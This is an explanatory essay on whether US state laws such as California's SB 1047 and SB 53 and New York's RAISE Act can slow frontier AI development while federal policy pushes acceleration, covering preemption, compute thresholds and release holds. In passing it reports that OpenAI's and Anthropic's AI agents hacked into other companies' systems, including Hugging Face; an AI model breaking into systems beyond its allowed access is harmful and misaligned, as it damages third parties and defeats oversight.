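# Can state AI regulation slow frontier model development when federal policy favours acceleration?

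## What do Washington and the states each want from AI developers?

US states regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, through statutes and lawsuits aimed at the companies that build them. California and New York have passed laws about these models, and since mid-2026 state attorneys general (each state's chief lawyer, elected in most states) have asked courts to restrict the training of new ones. Over the same period, President Donald Trump's administration has tried to speed up AI development and remove state rules that hinder it.

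Washington broadly wants developers to build fast and look after safety themselves. The state laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 does. Some state officials want much more than this, and their further demands might delay development.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The models that fit this description change every few months, and it is too vague for a statute, so legislators needed a numerical threshold. Most chose more than 10^26 operations of training computation, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used this threshold to determine which developers had to report to the federal government. Trump revoked the order, but the threshold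 remains in state law.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would need just under four months to train the model. At two dollars per chip-hour, the computing would cost around $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

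A compute threshold appeals to legislators because developers have to book chips before training starts, so they know how much computing power they will use, whereas nobody knows in advance what the finished model will be able to do. The cost of that much computing power also keeps universities and most start-ups out of the law's reach.

But computation is only a proxy for capability. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a company can transfer much of a large model's skill to a smaller one by training it on the large model's answers. Chips also get cheaper, so a threshold that was high in 2023 covers more models each year, yet it may miss some that matter.

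Several state laws also apply a revenue test, and the heaviest duties usually fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The American companies mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives asked frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, they contacted only five, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*.

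### Who may regulate them

A state can pass a safety law without Washington's permission because it has the police power, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. States use the same power to close unsanitary restaurants. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but its power to regulate commerce among the states covers nearly anything that companies sell nationally. That power is the basis for federal car safety standards, and it easily covers an AI model that a company trains in one state and sells in all fifty.

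So both levels of government can regulate the same developer. Where their rules collide, valid federal law wins, and the state rule gives way. This is preemption. It can come about in two ways:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into the statute. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, so no state can cap the fare on a flight.
- **Implied preemption:** Congress has not spelled it out, and a court infers it, either because federal rules fill the whole field or because the state rule gets in their way. Federal regulators in the 1980s deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. In 2000 the Supreme Court therefore rejected an injured driver's negligence claim against Honda for leaving an airbag out.

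How much state law survives federal preemption depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and allows stricter state rules, as with the minimum wage, which states can set above the federal rate. Ceiling preemption bars states from adding their own requirements in the area. For example, a state cannot require its own version of the nutrition panel on a cereal box, even a better one.

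A federal floor would still let states impose stricter rules than Congress did, which might delay a frontier model, but a federal ceiling would prevent this. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither for frontier models. The order Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws (Executive Order 14365) does not itself displace any of them, according to BakerHostetler lawyers writing on Mondaq. Those laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

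### The federal policy of acceleration

The federal policy dates from January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and signed a new one, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. The new order directed federal agencies to put innovation and competitiveness first and to reduce regulatory burdens on AI.

On July 23, 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which presents "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in AI as a national security imperative. The administration issued three more executive orders with it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One sped up the building of data centres, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third barred federal agencies from buying language models that do not put accuracy and "ideological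 neutrality" first.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, issued amid fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks, asks developers to give the government access to advanced models about a month before publication. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order could in principle delay a release, though a developer that already spends a month on its own final testing would lose no time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that they did not expect it to delay them much.

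On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (The administration now prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

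The document is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

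Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. None of its four layers specifies a finding that would stop a training run or hold back a release. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Those present read that differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

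### What the November 2026 elections changed

The president's policy is to accelerate AI development, but his party lost control of Congress on November 3, 2026. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some of the winners want a pause instead. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote the day after the election that the agenda for "Day 1" had to include "a pause on advanced AI development", and that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed.

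Democrats do not have the votes to turn that into law. Most bills need 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Trump promised on election night to veto what Democrats send him, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and he has since declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)".

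The new majorities can investigate and block bills without him, and blocking bills probably matters more for the states. The National Law Review now considers congressional preemption of state AI laws far less likely, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill on frontier models, along those lines.

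Democrats made similar gains in the states themselves:

| Office | Result of the 2026 elections |
|---|---|
| Governors | Democrats go from 24 to 30 of 50 |
| Full control of a state's government | Democrats add Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, for 22 states in all |
| Elected attorneys general | Democrats take Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas |

The figure of six states with new one-party control comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats flip Georgia state House* (2026), and the total of 22 comes from The New Republic's *Democrats Flip Two More Governor’s Offices in Massive Win* (2026). Roughly seven in ten Americans will soon live in a state with a Democratic attorney general, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). Attorneys general typically have wide discretion over which cases to bring,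 and they need no new statute to bring one.

It is less clear that voters wanted any of this to apply to frontier models. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures combine the two subjects, and someone angry about a local data centre may have no opinion on training runs. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is much more likely anyway. NPR reports that many of the incoming attorneys general campaigned on price gouging, digital surveillance and antitrust. They will also hear from businesses in their own states. More officials could now take action against a frontier developer, but there is little evidence yet of how many intend to.

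### What counts as slowing

Slowing AI down can mean slowing development, so that a company takes longer to train a more capable model, or slowing release, so that the company takes longer to make that model available.

A developer can build and use a model before releasing it to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added 150 organisations to the group, Fortune reported. Anthropic could use the model itself while the general public waited.

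Which kind of delay is worth having depends on the danger one has in mind. If the worry is that strangers will misuse a model to break into computer systems, holding back the release deals with much of it. If the worry is that the developer will lose control of the model, or will use it in-house to build a still more capable one, a late release helps very little. (It may help indirectly, since a company that cannot sell one model has less money to train the next, but investors can cover that gap for quite a while.)

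Both kinds of delay are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe when something would have happened without the state's action. A developer that announces a postponement a month after a new law takes effect may have postponed for reasons unrelated to the law.

Changing a developer's safety practice is different from slowing development in either sense. A company can publish a safety framework (its account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks), hire an auditor and report incidents to a state office while still finishing the training run on the planned day. These steps may make the model safer, and a law should not be dismissed because it achieves only that. The four layers of the White House Accord, on their face, change only safety practice, and so do many of the duties that states have imposed.

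People disagree about state AI regulation on three points. The first is whether states are a useful place to regulate. The California or New York legislature can act while Congress is stuck, but it governs only part of a national industry. The second is whether state laws do more harm than good. Critics say that differing state rules burden developers without making anyone safer, while supporters answer that the duties are modest and the companies very rich. The third is what states may lawfully do. Even if a law is useful and easy to comply with, courts could strike it down because it burdens interstate commerce, compels speech, or regulates an area Congress has reserved for federal law.

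## What would a state law have to do to slow a frontier developer?

A state requirement slows a developer only if it falls on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A frontier company gathers data, trains a model, tests it, releases it and uses it to help build the next one. If one of these tasks takes a month longer and the next cannot start without it, everything afterwards moves back a month. Paperwork that a compliance team does while development continues adds salary costs but doesn't cause a delay.

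Two bills contain the strongest duties that state legislatures have passed for frontier models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). New York's governor signed the RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), only after legislators agreed to replace most of it. Neither bill bound a developer in its original form, so we can only infer from the clauses how a company would have responded and whether development would have slowed.

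### Six kinds of duty, from weakest to strongest

A requirement to publish a safety framework or a report on a new model can cause the least delay. It can hold up a release if the document has to come out first, but the company can write it while training and testing the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to California's governor. Publication might still cause some delay indirectly, because a company that has publicly promised to run a test before release will find it awkward to skip the test.

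Incident reporting also takes little time. RAISE gave a developer 72 hours to tell the state about a safety incident, and required the date, the reason the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer can provide this without stopping a training run. The report could lead to delay if officials respond by investigating or suing, or if executives pause a run to find out what went wrong before they sign anything.

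An independent audit adds work for engineers because an outsider has to inspect the systems and question the people who run them. The delay depends on whether a release has to wait for the result. SB 1047 required an annual audit from 2026 that was not tied to release dates, and Anthropic understood that developers could decline the auditor's recommendations. A stricter law could require each model to pass an audit before it goes on sale, and a shortage of qualified auditors might then hold up several companies at once. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, complained that auditors would have no standard measures of AI safety to work from.

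A developer must meet a condition on release before customers can use its finished model. The legislature can set a fixed waiting period, require an agency's approval, or name a standard the model must meet. SB 1047 and RAISE both named a standard, "unreasonable risk", and left the developer to judge first whether its model met it. A developer that thinks its model is safe enough loses no time under such a clause, unless the attorney general disagrees and persuades a court. It can also test unfinished versions during training, so little testing remains at the end. If the condition covers only public release, the developer can still use the model internally.

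Fines may not change its mind. A company at the $500 million revenue line takes in about $1.4 million a day, or $82 million over 60 days. If half of that depended on having the new model out, a 60-day wait would cost $41 million, whereas RAISE capped the fine for a first violation at $10 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model and pay. (Both bills also let the attorney general seek an injunction, and a company cannot simply budget for one of those.)

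Liability for harm can in principle cause more delay than a release condition, because it also covers damage done by a model inside the company, and a developer cannot remove it by passing a test. In practice it may well cause less. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the same company $1 billion in damages. Waiting 60 days to improve the safeguards pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that judgment by about four percentage points, and few executives would expect so large a reduction for an ordinary release. The company would also pay the damages years later, and it could not pay more than it owns. Liability should work best when the danger is large and the developer can foresee it, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

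Courts usually ask whether a developer took reasonable care. Under SB 1047, they could consider whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison protects every developer if they all release quickly, but if one starts to wait, the others will find it harder to show that they took reasonable care.

A ban on training could delay a developer the most, because it stops the work itself. But a six-month ban would probably set a developer back by less than six months, because researchers could keep running smaller experiments, refine existing models and develop better methods to use once the ban ended. Neither SB 1047 nor RAISE contained such a ban, though a state might get a similar result by withholding land or electricity from data centres.

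A strongly worded law does not necessarily slow developers. The New York State Senate (2026), in its later amendment to RAISE, barred large frontier developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is weaker than a licence to train, because the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, which a company that spends $140 million on a training run would hardly notice.

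### A 60-day hold, worked through

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any real company. A developer trains a new model every 180 days, releases each one on the day training ends, and starts on the next immediately. A state then imposes a 60-day hold on every new model. The effect depends on what the company may do during those 60 days:

| What the hold covers | Length of cycle | Models a year | Sixth model finishes training | Sixth model reaches the public |
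|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 180 days | 2.0 | Day 1,080 | Day 1,080 |
| Public release only | 180 days | 2.0 | Day 1,080 | Day 1,140 |
| Public release and internal use | 240 days | 1.5 | Day 1,380 | Day 1,440 |
| Both, but the review runs alongside training | 180 days | 2.0 | Day 1,080 | Day 1,080 |

If the hold covers only public release, customers get every model 60 days late, but training stays on schedule and the lag doesn't grow. If the hold also bars internal use, and the developer needs each model to build the next, each model adds 60 days to the lag, and training is 300 days behind by the sixth model.

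A real company would probably fall between those two cases. During the hold it could gather data, plan the next run and do other work that does not require the new model. If it got 40 days' worth of work done, it would lose only 20 days, so the cycle would be 200 days and it would train about 1.8 models a year. The more a company relies on its newest model to write code and produce training data for the next one, the closer it comes to losing the full 60 days.

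A review that runs alongside training adds no delay, but some dangerous abilities may appear only near the end of training, and reviewers who finish the same day as the training run will have had little chance to look for them. A state that wants a thorough check of the finished model probably has to accept some delay.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as expensive modifications of those models. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage.

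Unlike most state proposals, it began to apply before training did. A developer first had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced and highly skilled attackers;
- build the capability to carry out a full shutdown;
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, including tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

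Much of this would have delayed only the first model, since the developer could reuse the security and paperwork for the second. The security requirement seems the slowest to meet, because defending a company against the world's best hackers can take years. But the bill required only "reasonable" protections that suited the risks, so a developer could have started training before its security was perfect.

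A full shutdown meant that the developer stopped training the model and stopped running every copy and modified version under its control. It did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models on them. The bill required developers to have the ability to carry out a full shutdown and to state in writing when they would use it. No official could trigger a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and a company that had built the capability would struggle to argue that stopping was impossible.

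After training the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model".

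That last phrase would have greatly affected the speed of development, because using a new model to write its successor's code is not training or evaluating the new model. Read literally, the bill would have barred a developer from using one model to build the next if the first was too dangerous to release. This is the 240-day case in the illustration, except that the wait would have lasted until the developer had dealt with the risk, which could have taken 60 days, a year or no time at all.

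But nobody had to approve the model before it was used or released. The developer only had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the first use or release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $140 million of computing, the maximums would be $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

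Wiener argued for acting early because, he said, society tends to wait for technology to do harm and then wring its hands. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. After the legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company wrote on August 21, 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the burden on companies like itself was manageable. It liked that the bill tied liability to the quality of a developer's safety protocol, which would reward protocols that worked. It still worried that the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach".

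On the same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that his bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the risk that companies would "simply not release models in California". Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing weapons risks that it thought were the federal government's responsibility. But it named no clause that would delay a training run or a release.

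In a letter dated August 2, Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047 regulated developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly", whereas technology law had mostly left companies alone until they dealt with consumers. It also expected officers to hesitate before signing risk statements under penalty of perjury, and warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the state had it shut down. The bill was amended after the letter, and the version that passed had no perjury penalty for the compliance statement, but the objection to regulating unreleased models still applied. The firm also argued that developers could escape the law by moving out of state. If so, the law would have slowed them less than the rest of the letter suggests.

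The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He worried about curtailing innovation, but did not claim that the bill would delay any particular model.

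The point about smaller models has some force. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. That is a reason to widen the law rather than abandon it. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The same model that drafts emails may also be able to plan a cyberattack, so a law about catastrophic misuse has to apply to the model however most customers use it.

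Newsom remained open to state regulation. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

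### How New York's RAISE bill lost its release bar

The New York legislature passed RAISE, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, on June 12, 2025. It was simpler than SB 1047 and required no audit, no shutdown capability and no action before training. Its strongest provision forbade large developers to deploy any frontier model that made critical harm unreasonably likely. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

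The RAISE bill's ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk also applied to the developer's own use of the model, because the bill defined "deploy" to include it. The exceptions covered training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating that model or others, and complying with the law. They did not include using one model to develop another. So RAISE, like SB 1047, would as worded have stopped a company from using such a model to build its next one. The bill also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's answers, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, so training a smaller model this way was not a reliable way to avoid the ban.

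Governor Kathy Hochul chose not to veto the bill and used New York's chapter amendment process, in which a governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back a few provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had proposed extending to 15 days, but not the bar on releasing unsafe models.

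In her approval message, Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Berman and Oberfield (2025) report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. This fairly describes the release bar, since the bill never explained how much risk was unreasonable. But judges regularly apply standards like this in negligence cases, and Hochul could have asked the legislature to define the term if she wanted more precision. Lobbying probably helps explain the changes to the bill. Berman and Oberfield write that technology companies pressed their views aggressively, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to industry pressure.

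The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and removed the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction under the act. The law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little does not face the heaviest duties.

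The sponsors still considered the result a win. Bores told City & State New York that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But a future legislature that wanted to slow development would need to do more than restore the deleted sentence. The amendment also narrowed "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties, so the restored ban would still let a company keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one.

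## Why do advocates of safer AI turn to the states?

Despite the veto of SB 1047 and the weakening of RAISE, the sponsors of both bills still think the states are a good place to regulate frontier AI. They argue that Congress has not acted, that a state as large as California can put real pressure on developers, and that other states will copy a law once one state passes it. Another argument is that companies facing many state laws may accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules.

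Someone can accept all of this without wanting AI development to slow down, and for a long time most of the sponsors did not want it to.

### Do the sponsors want a slowdown?

Senator Scott Wiener said that "innovation and safety can go hand in hand" when SB 1047 went to the governor in 2024 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In February 2026 he still described SB 53 as pro-innovation (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Three advocacy groups formally sponsored SB 53: Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. The endorsements in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, are mostly about transparency and trust, and in one the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, said that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation.

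The sponsors of state AI safety laws began calling for slower AI development in 2026. In September, after reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to pace their work until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, describes a deal that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders would verify. By November Wiener was saying "We need to slow this down", according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in December he called for a block on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems)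 until strong guardrails exist, and for a cap on computing power used for research and training.

But the lawmakers addressed these requests to the companies and to Congress. In the September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they called coordinated pacing initiatives "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". That claim is awkward for people who have spent years promoting state laws, although they added that a pact would not replace action by governments. Groups campaigning for an outright pause, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly ask for an international treaty, because a halt in one place would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. The main exception is the attorneys general who have asked courts to restrict training.

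### Congress has not acted

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work in sales at Google, told a Washington panel in December that states had stepped in because Congress had not. He called the states "laboratories of democracy", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Scott Wiener has made the same complaint more angrily. His campaign's *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform* (2026) accuses Congress of having done "absolutely nothing", and in February he called it "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules while telling the states not to pass any either.

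This is a fair description of Congress, and it may stay true for some time. Neither Fiefia nor his fellow panellist Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

It is unclear whether states can do the job instead. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. Yet most frontier laws address catastrophic risk, and his own Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans for models above the 10^26 threshold. He may see such a law as a stopgap until Congress passes something better.

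The laboratory comparison also fits this subject badly. Justice Louis Brandeis, who made it famous in 1932, wrote that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". But if California's rules fail to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, people in Ohio will get sick too. And if catastrophes are rare, ten years without one in both California and Texas would reveal almost nothing about which state had the better law. States can still learn from each other about smaller questions, such as whether companies file incident reports on time and what an audit costs.

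States also lack some of the federal government's expertise. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, officials would need some classified information. Anthropic has tested its models for this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that maintains the country's warheads, and no state has an equivalent. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

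Butler doubts that existing federal agencies have the necessary expertise either, so the federal government may not have much better technical staff than the states. How much the shortage matters depends on the law. A lawyer can check whether a company has published its safety framework, but deciding whether a model poses an unreasonable risk takes specialists and sometimes secret information. A state therefore needs the most expertise to enforce a law that could delay a release, and it has little reason to hire experts for a law that only requires disclosure.

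### How much leverage does California have?

Wiener told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that California would "definitely set a standard for other states" because of the size of its economy and its role in technology. Governor Newsom's office reports in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state and that more than half of global venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024 went to the Bay Area.

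Wiener's claim rests on two sources of state power. A company that breaks California's rules could lose its Californian customers, and a company with its offices, staff and executives in California is within easy reach of the state's courts.

The market argument relies on what the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect, in which companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. When California set tight limits on car exhaust, carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner car for the whole country than to run two production lines. The effect requires that the market be worth more to the company than it costs to comply, that the company be unable to serve that market separately at low cost, and that it be unable to escape the rule by moving. California could set its own emissions standards only because Congress had given it special permission, and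 in 2025 Congress voted to revoke that permission for the state's newest standards.

For AI, the effect should be strong for some duties and weak for others. A developer normally trains one model for all its customers, so if California requires better protection against theft during training, or a particular safety test, the developer won't train a second model to lower standards for Nevada. A safety framework on a company's website is also the same in every state.

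Release dates are much easier to vary from state to state. Suppose a new model would earn a developer $10 million a day nationwide, including $1.4 million from California, which has about 14% of the national economy. If California imposed a 60-day hold, delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer $600 million, while delaying it only in California would cost $84 million. Most companies would delay only in California, and they know how to do it. In 2022 Meta switched off some of its face filters in Texas and Illinois because of those states' privacy laws but kept them on elsewhere.

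A large market gives a state no leverage over a model that the developer keeps for its own use, because the developer has no sales to lose. The state has to rely on the company's presence in the state instead. To slow development, and not only release within its borders, a state probably has to regulate training or internal use directly, and it needs the company to stay where its courts can easily reach it.

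### Has anyone left?

Companies have often warned that they might leave. OpenAI predicted an exodus over SB 1047, and StateScoop reports that critics of the much milder SB 53 also expected it to push AI development out of the state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that differing rules could lead some services to leave the states where compliance is hardest.

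There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving California because of its AI laws. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and transgender pupils, and a month later he supported SB 1047. The lack of departures is only weak evidence that a state can pass strict AI laws without driving developers away, because SB 1047 never took effect and few companies would relocate over SB 53, which both Anthropic and Meta welcomed, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

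The European Union gives a better idea of what companies do when a large market has stricter rules. It has about 450 million people, more than ten times as many as California, and several companies have made Europeans wait:

| Company | What it held back in the EU | What happened to training |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its Bard chatbot, which reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | Continued |
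| Apple | Its Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones | Continued |
| Meta | Its Meta AI assistant, until March 2025 | Continued, but without European users' posts for almost a year |

Of the three cases, Meta's comes closest to a delay in training. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to stop its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta agreed. Less than six weeks later it released Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time. Losing one source of text did not stop the company from training, and the other two cases delayed only local release.

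The comparison with California is imperfect because these disputes were about privacy and competition law, and none of the rules required a developer to wait before training a model. Apple also had an interest in making European regulation look bad for Europeans. Still, each company chose to delay its product locally when it could, as one would expect from the arithmetic of a 60-day hold.

A company's threat to leave can sway a state even if the company stays. StateScoop attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to fears that the bill would drive talent and investment elsewhere. That claim goes further than his veto message supports, but no governor of California can ignore the taxes that AI companies and their employees pay. As the state that hosts the developers, California has the most power over them and the most to lose by using it. If it slows them down, Californians bear much of the cost,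 while everyone benefits from a safer model.

### What happened as the laws spread?

New York's legislature passed RAISE three months before California's passed SB 53, but Hochul later used California's text to replace most of RAISE. Wiener's office gives a simpler account, in which California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York built on it with RAISE, and Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

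California's law, SB 53, first spread by weakening a stronger one in New York. New York still improved on SB 53 in places. For example, it requires incident reports within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days. Illinois then added an audit requirement, which took two years to get from California's vetoed SB 1047 into an Illinois statute. Wiener had left that requirement out of SB 53, and he predicted in February that it might come back under California's next governor. Neither California nor New York has revived the ban on unsafe releases.

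Other states have also been slower to copy California's law than the phrase "model for the nation" in Newsom's announcement suggests. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* found similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois, all of which lean Democratic or are closely divided. In Republican Utah, Fiefia's bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

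People who want strict regulation have reason to worry about weak laws, which let a governor say the state has dealt with the problem and give governors elsewhere a ready alternative to a strong bill. Hochul's use of SB 53 fits that worry well. But without SB 53 she might have vetoed RAISE, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, leaving New York with no such law. The sponsors of these modest laws clearly still want stronger ones. In February Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, but by November he wanted mandatory testing, audits and a kill switch. It is harder to tell whether other legislators still want stronger laws.

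### Trading state laws for a federal one

Sponsors of state bills usually say they want to set an example for Congress. A blunter argument is that state laws create bargaining leverage, because a company that dislikes dealing with many different laws might agree to real federal duties if Congress removed the differences.

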